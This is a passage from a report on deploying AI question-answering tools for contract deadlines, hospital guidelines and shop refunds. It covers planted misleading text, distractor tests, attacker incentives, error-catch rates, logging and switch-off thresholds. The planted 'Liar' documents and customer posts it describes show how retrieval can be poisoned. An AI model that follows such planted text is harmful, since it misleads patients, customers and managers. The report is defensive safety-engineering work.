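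| Pages with customers' posts | Any customer | A refund, or amusement | Yes, but many customers may be affected | Perhaps nobody for weeks |

### The supplier's contract: use with measured review

The company can't exclude the supplier's text, because that text is the contract. A supplier could profit from a misreading, and the company would find out too late. Managers should therefore use the tool for deadlines only if they check every answer against the contract and the company has measured how many errors they catch.

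The required catch rate depends on how often the tool is wrong. If it gives a wrong deadline for 2% of questions, managers must catch 95% of the errors to keep undetected errors at one in 1,000 questions. If it is wrong for 10% of questions about contracts with separate distributor terms, they must catch 99% of those errors to reach the same level. To support a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, managers must catch all of 59 planted errors in a test. For a catch rate of at least 99%, they must catch all of 299.

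The decision depends on this catch rate. If managers catch too few errors, the company should not use the tool for deadlines, although it could keep it for questions where a mistake would do little harm, such as which currency an invoice uses.

A manager could also find the deadline in the contract first and use the tool only to check it. This saves no time, but the manager can reread the contract if the tool gives a different date.

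### The hospital: locked guideline only

For general questions about treatment, the hospital can use the system only with guidelines that no one but a few named people can change. Outsiders then can't add text, and the people who can have little reason to mislead. A span model, which answers by extracting part of the text, can still return "give amoxicillin" without "do not", so the system must show each recommendation in full, with its heading.

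This outcome depends on whether the collection is really closed. The hospital can check by asking someone without approval rights to try to add a harmless test page. If that page or an old version of the guideline appears in the search results, or if tests show that the system still cuts off warnings, the hospital should stop using the system until it has fixed the problem.

The hospital should not let the system answer treatment questions from web pages or from text that patients supply. Even GPT-5 usually followed a single "Liar" document on general health questions. Patients rarely mean to mislead, but they can misremember a reaction or paste in advice from a website. Someone who wants a particular painkiller may also falsely report reactions to all the others.

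Ignoring patients' messages would be dangerous too, because they may contain the only mention of a real allergy. The software can show the patient's sentence beside the guideline, marked as unconfirmed, without drawing a conclusion from it. Once a clinician has confirmed the allergy with the patient and entered it in the record, staff are responsible for that text and the system can treat it as a restricted source.

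### The shop: own pages without review, posts excluded

A shop can use a refund assistant without reviewing its answers if the assistant reads only help pages that staff maintain. Outsiders can't plant text in those pages, and the shop can usually make up for a wrong answer by compensating the customer.

A rough calculation shows when review would pay. Suppose a wrong promise costs the shop £40, checking one answer costs 25 pence, and the checkers catch 80% of wrong promises. Checking every answer then saves money only if the share of wrong promises exceeds

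$$\frac{0.25}{0.8 \times 40} \approx 0.8\%$$

Below that rate, honouring the mistakes is cheaper than preventing them. But if the shop refuses to honour them, customers bear the loss, and the shop needs a review step or should send refund questions to staff.

The calculation leaves out cases where the assistant wrongly tells a customer that they can't return an item. Many of these customers will keep it. The shop then receives no complaint and makes a small profit from the error, so staff should regularly check a random sample of refusals.

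Where customers can post on the pages an assistant searches, the assistant is fit for use only with restricted sources. It must answer refund questions from text written by staff, which requires software that can distinguish that text from customers' posts. Some sites print customer comments directly below the official text, and a search step may fetch both as one passage. A shop that can't separate them should not use the assistant for refund questions.

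### Would a real attacker bother?

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that many of the attacks researchers study would happen. They surveyed defences against small changes to an input, mostly an image, and couldn't find a convincing example of a real system where an attacker would need to make a change that nobody can see. In the popular example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it, an attacker could more easily knock the sign over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

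The objection applies to documents too. A supplier who wants customers to miss a deadline can hide a short time limit in a long schedule. This misleads people as well as software, so the supplier doesn't need a sentence designed for software. Someone with access to the hospital's guideline could just delete the warning.

An attacker may only need to submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. For example, a customer could ask the refund assistant the same question in fifty wordings and save the reply that wrongly promises a refund. Training on distractors does not defend against this attack, and makes it easier if the training also causes more ordinary errors.

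Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with his colleagues on part of this. In his view, whether an attacker can easily find and repeat errors matters more than how many errors are possible, and a developer should estimate how often attackers will be present. In one image example, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. EXCISE had a similar break-even point for medical distractors. Few supply contracts are likely to contain a clause written to fool software, so a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs is hard to justify for a system that reads them, but it may be worthwhile for one that reads public posts.

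Distractors are only partly open to this criticism. They are ordinary sentences, and they expose a system's reliance on words shared between the question and the text, which can also cause errors in documents that nobody wrote to mislead. An amended contract may contain the old and new notice periods in almost identical sentences. A patient's record may state that the patient's mother had a severe reaction to penicillin, in nearly the same words as a question about the patient. Gilmer and colleagues accept that errors found by adversaries are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible".

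Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary documents cause many such errors. Routine Wikipedia edits did little harm to the span models that Wu and colleagues tested, but those edits replaced the old wording, whereas an amended contract can show the old and new wording together. Irrelevant remarks in medical questions did more harm, but researchers had included them to distract the models.

An organisation can find out whether distractor tests are relevant to its own documents by comparing the tool's error rate on documents that contain a wrong answer similar to the right one with its error rate on the rest. Suppose a fifth of the contracts have a second, similar deadline, and the tool is wrong for 8% of questions about those contracts and 1% of questions about the others. The overall error rate is 2.4%, and two-thirds of the errors come from the contracts with two deadlines, so distractor tests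 would be a good guide to what needs fixing. If the two rates were equal, the tests would have little relevance for that organisation.

The argument from ordinary documents is therefore a good reason to run distractor tests, but not a reason to treat their scores as error rates in real use.

### Comparing the system with the search it replaces

Rejecting a contract tool because it makes mistakes can leave an organisation with more errors, since managers who search on their own also miss clauses. In the Vals AI comparison, the AI systems were more accurate than lawyers working without AI.

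Safety engineers already compare new systems with existing ones. Hawkins and colleagues list an existing system's performance as one possible basis for setting an acceptable level of risk. Habli and colleagues describe a wildfire-detection satellite that must raise no more false alarms than the current service's average of 52 a month.

Another of their examples shows why a system should be compared with existing practice. A model trained to recommend sepsis treatment proposed a large, sudden change in the dose of a blood pressure drug in 35% of cases. Retraining reduced this to 8%, but clinicians made such changes in only 3% of the same cases.

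To test the contract tool fairly, the company would randomly assign real questions to managers who search as usual or to managers who use the tool. Experts who have read the contracts would count the errors left in the final answers after any checking, without knowing which group gave each answer. The company would also record how long each answer took.

"As usual" has to mean what people actually do. Habli and colleagues give the example of intensive care nurses, who should have a written prescription before they give a drug but sometimes act on a busy doctor's spoken instruction. A contracts manager may likewise rely on a colleague's memory or an old spreadsheet of dates. When the alternative is a long wait, the comparison should include the harm that delay causes. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, note that language models could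 take over roles where staff shortages delay work.

The comparison also needs many questions. Suppose managers get 30 of 1,000 answers wrong when searching on their own and 20 of another 1,000 wrong with the tool. The difference is one percentage point, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 points in favour of searching alone to 2.4 points in favour of the tool. At these error rates, the company would need about 1,900 questions in each group before the interval excluded zero.

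Some of those questions should be about misleading documents. Even if the tool does better than people on ordinary documents, people may do better on misleading ones, as they did with Jia and Liang's distractors.

The same error rate can have different effects. A call-centre agent who forgets the rule about sale items misinforms only their own customers, while an AI assistant with the same fault misinforms everyone who asks until someone corrects it. The people who benefit may also differ from those who are harmed, as when a shop saves on wages and its customers get wrong answers. Habli and colleagues want an ethical argument, placed above the technical ones, to rule out arrangements in which some groups bear risk without benefit. Kaas, Porter and colleagues apply such an argument to Dora, an AI telemedicine system, in *Ethics in conversation*.

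### Conditions after launch

An organisation can limit early mistakes by starting small. *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (Joselowitz, 2026) describes how the company behind Dora tests it on simulated patients, then uses clinical evidence gathered in stages to decide what may reach real ones. This is the company's own account. A hospital could start with non-urgent questions on one ward.

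The system needs a log from the first day. For each question, the log should record the answer, the passages the system fetched and their versions, the model version and what the reviewer did. It should include copies of the passages because someone who planted a false sentence can remove it later. A shop that discovers one wrong answer can also use the log to find every other customer who received it.

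The organisation should decide in advance when it will switch the system off. Engineers often build monitors that hand over to a simpler system when performance drops, but Habli and colleagues point out that live performance is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Question answering has the same difficulty, so people have to mark a random sample of the logged answers.

Suppose a shop accepts 1% wrong answers, checks 200 answers a week and stops the assistant if six or more are wrong. If the true rate is 1%, it will stop the assistant by chance about once in 62 weeks. If the rate rises to 5%, the shop has a 94% chance of stopping the assistant in the first week. The chance is only about 56% if the rate rises to 3%.

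A weekly sample of 200 answers is nearly useless for checking a limit of one error in 1,000, because at that rate it would contain an error only about one week in five. If even one serious error about a contract or drug allergy gets past a reviewer, the organisation should suspend that use until it has found the cause. Staff must be able to search by hand during a suspension, so they need to keep practising while the system is in use.

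Anyone who finds an error, including a customer, needs an easy way to report it. An incident report should include the logged passages and what the user did with the answer. Investigators then have to work out whether the error was ordinary or someone planted the text, because correcting the page is enough for an ordinary error, but an attacker can post the same sentence again.

Each confirmed incident also gives a new reason to doubt the assurance case. If a manager misses a deadline because of a clause about distributors, the company has to reconsider its claims about both the tool and the managers. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) presents software for keeping an assurance case up to date, using language models' resistance to attacks as its example.

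A system also needs new tests after a planned change such as retraining, which produces a new version of the model. Aftab's requirements for Hinata include retraining at least every quarter, or whenever accuracy in use drops by more than 3%. To check for such a drop, staff would have to mark nearly 400 replies, enough to measure an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points.

A system can become unfit for a use even if its model and search step stay the same. If the shop lets customers comment on its help pages, anyone can write text that the assistant reads. The shop can then no longer use the assistant without review, unless it keeps the comments out of the search.
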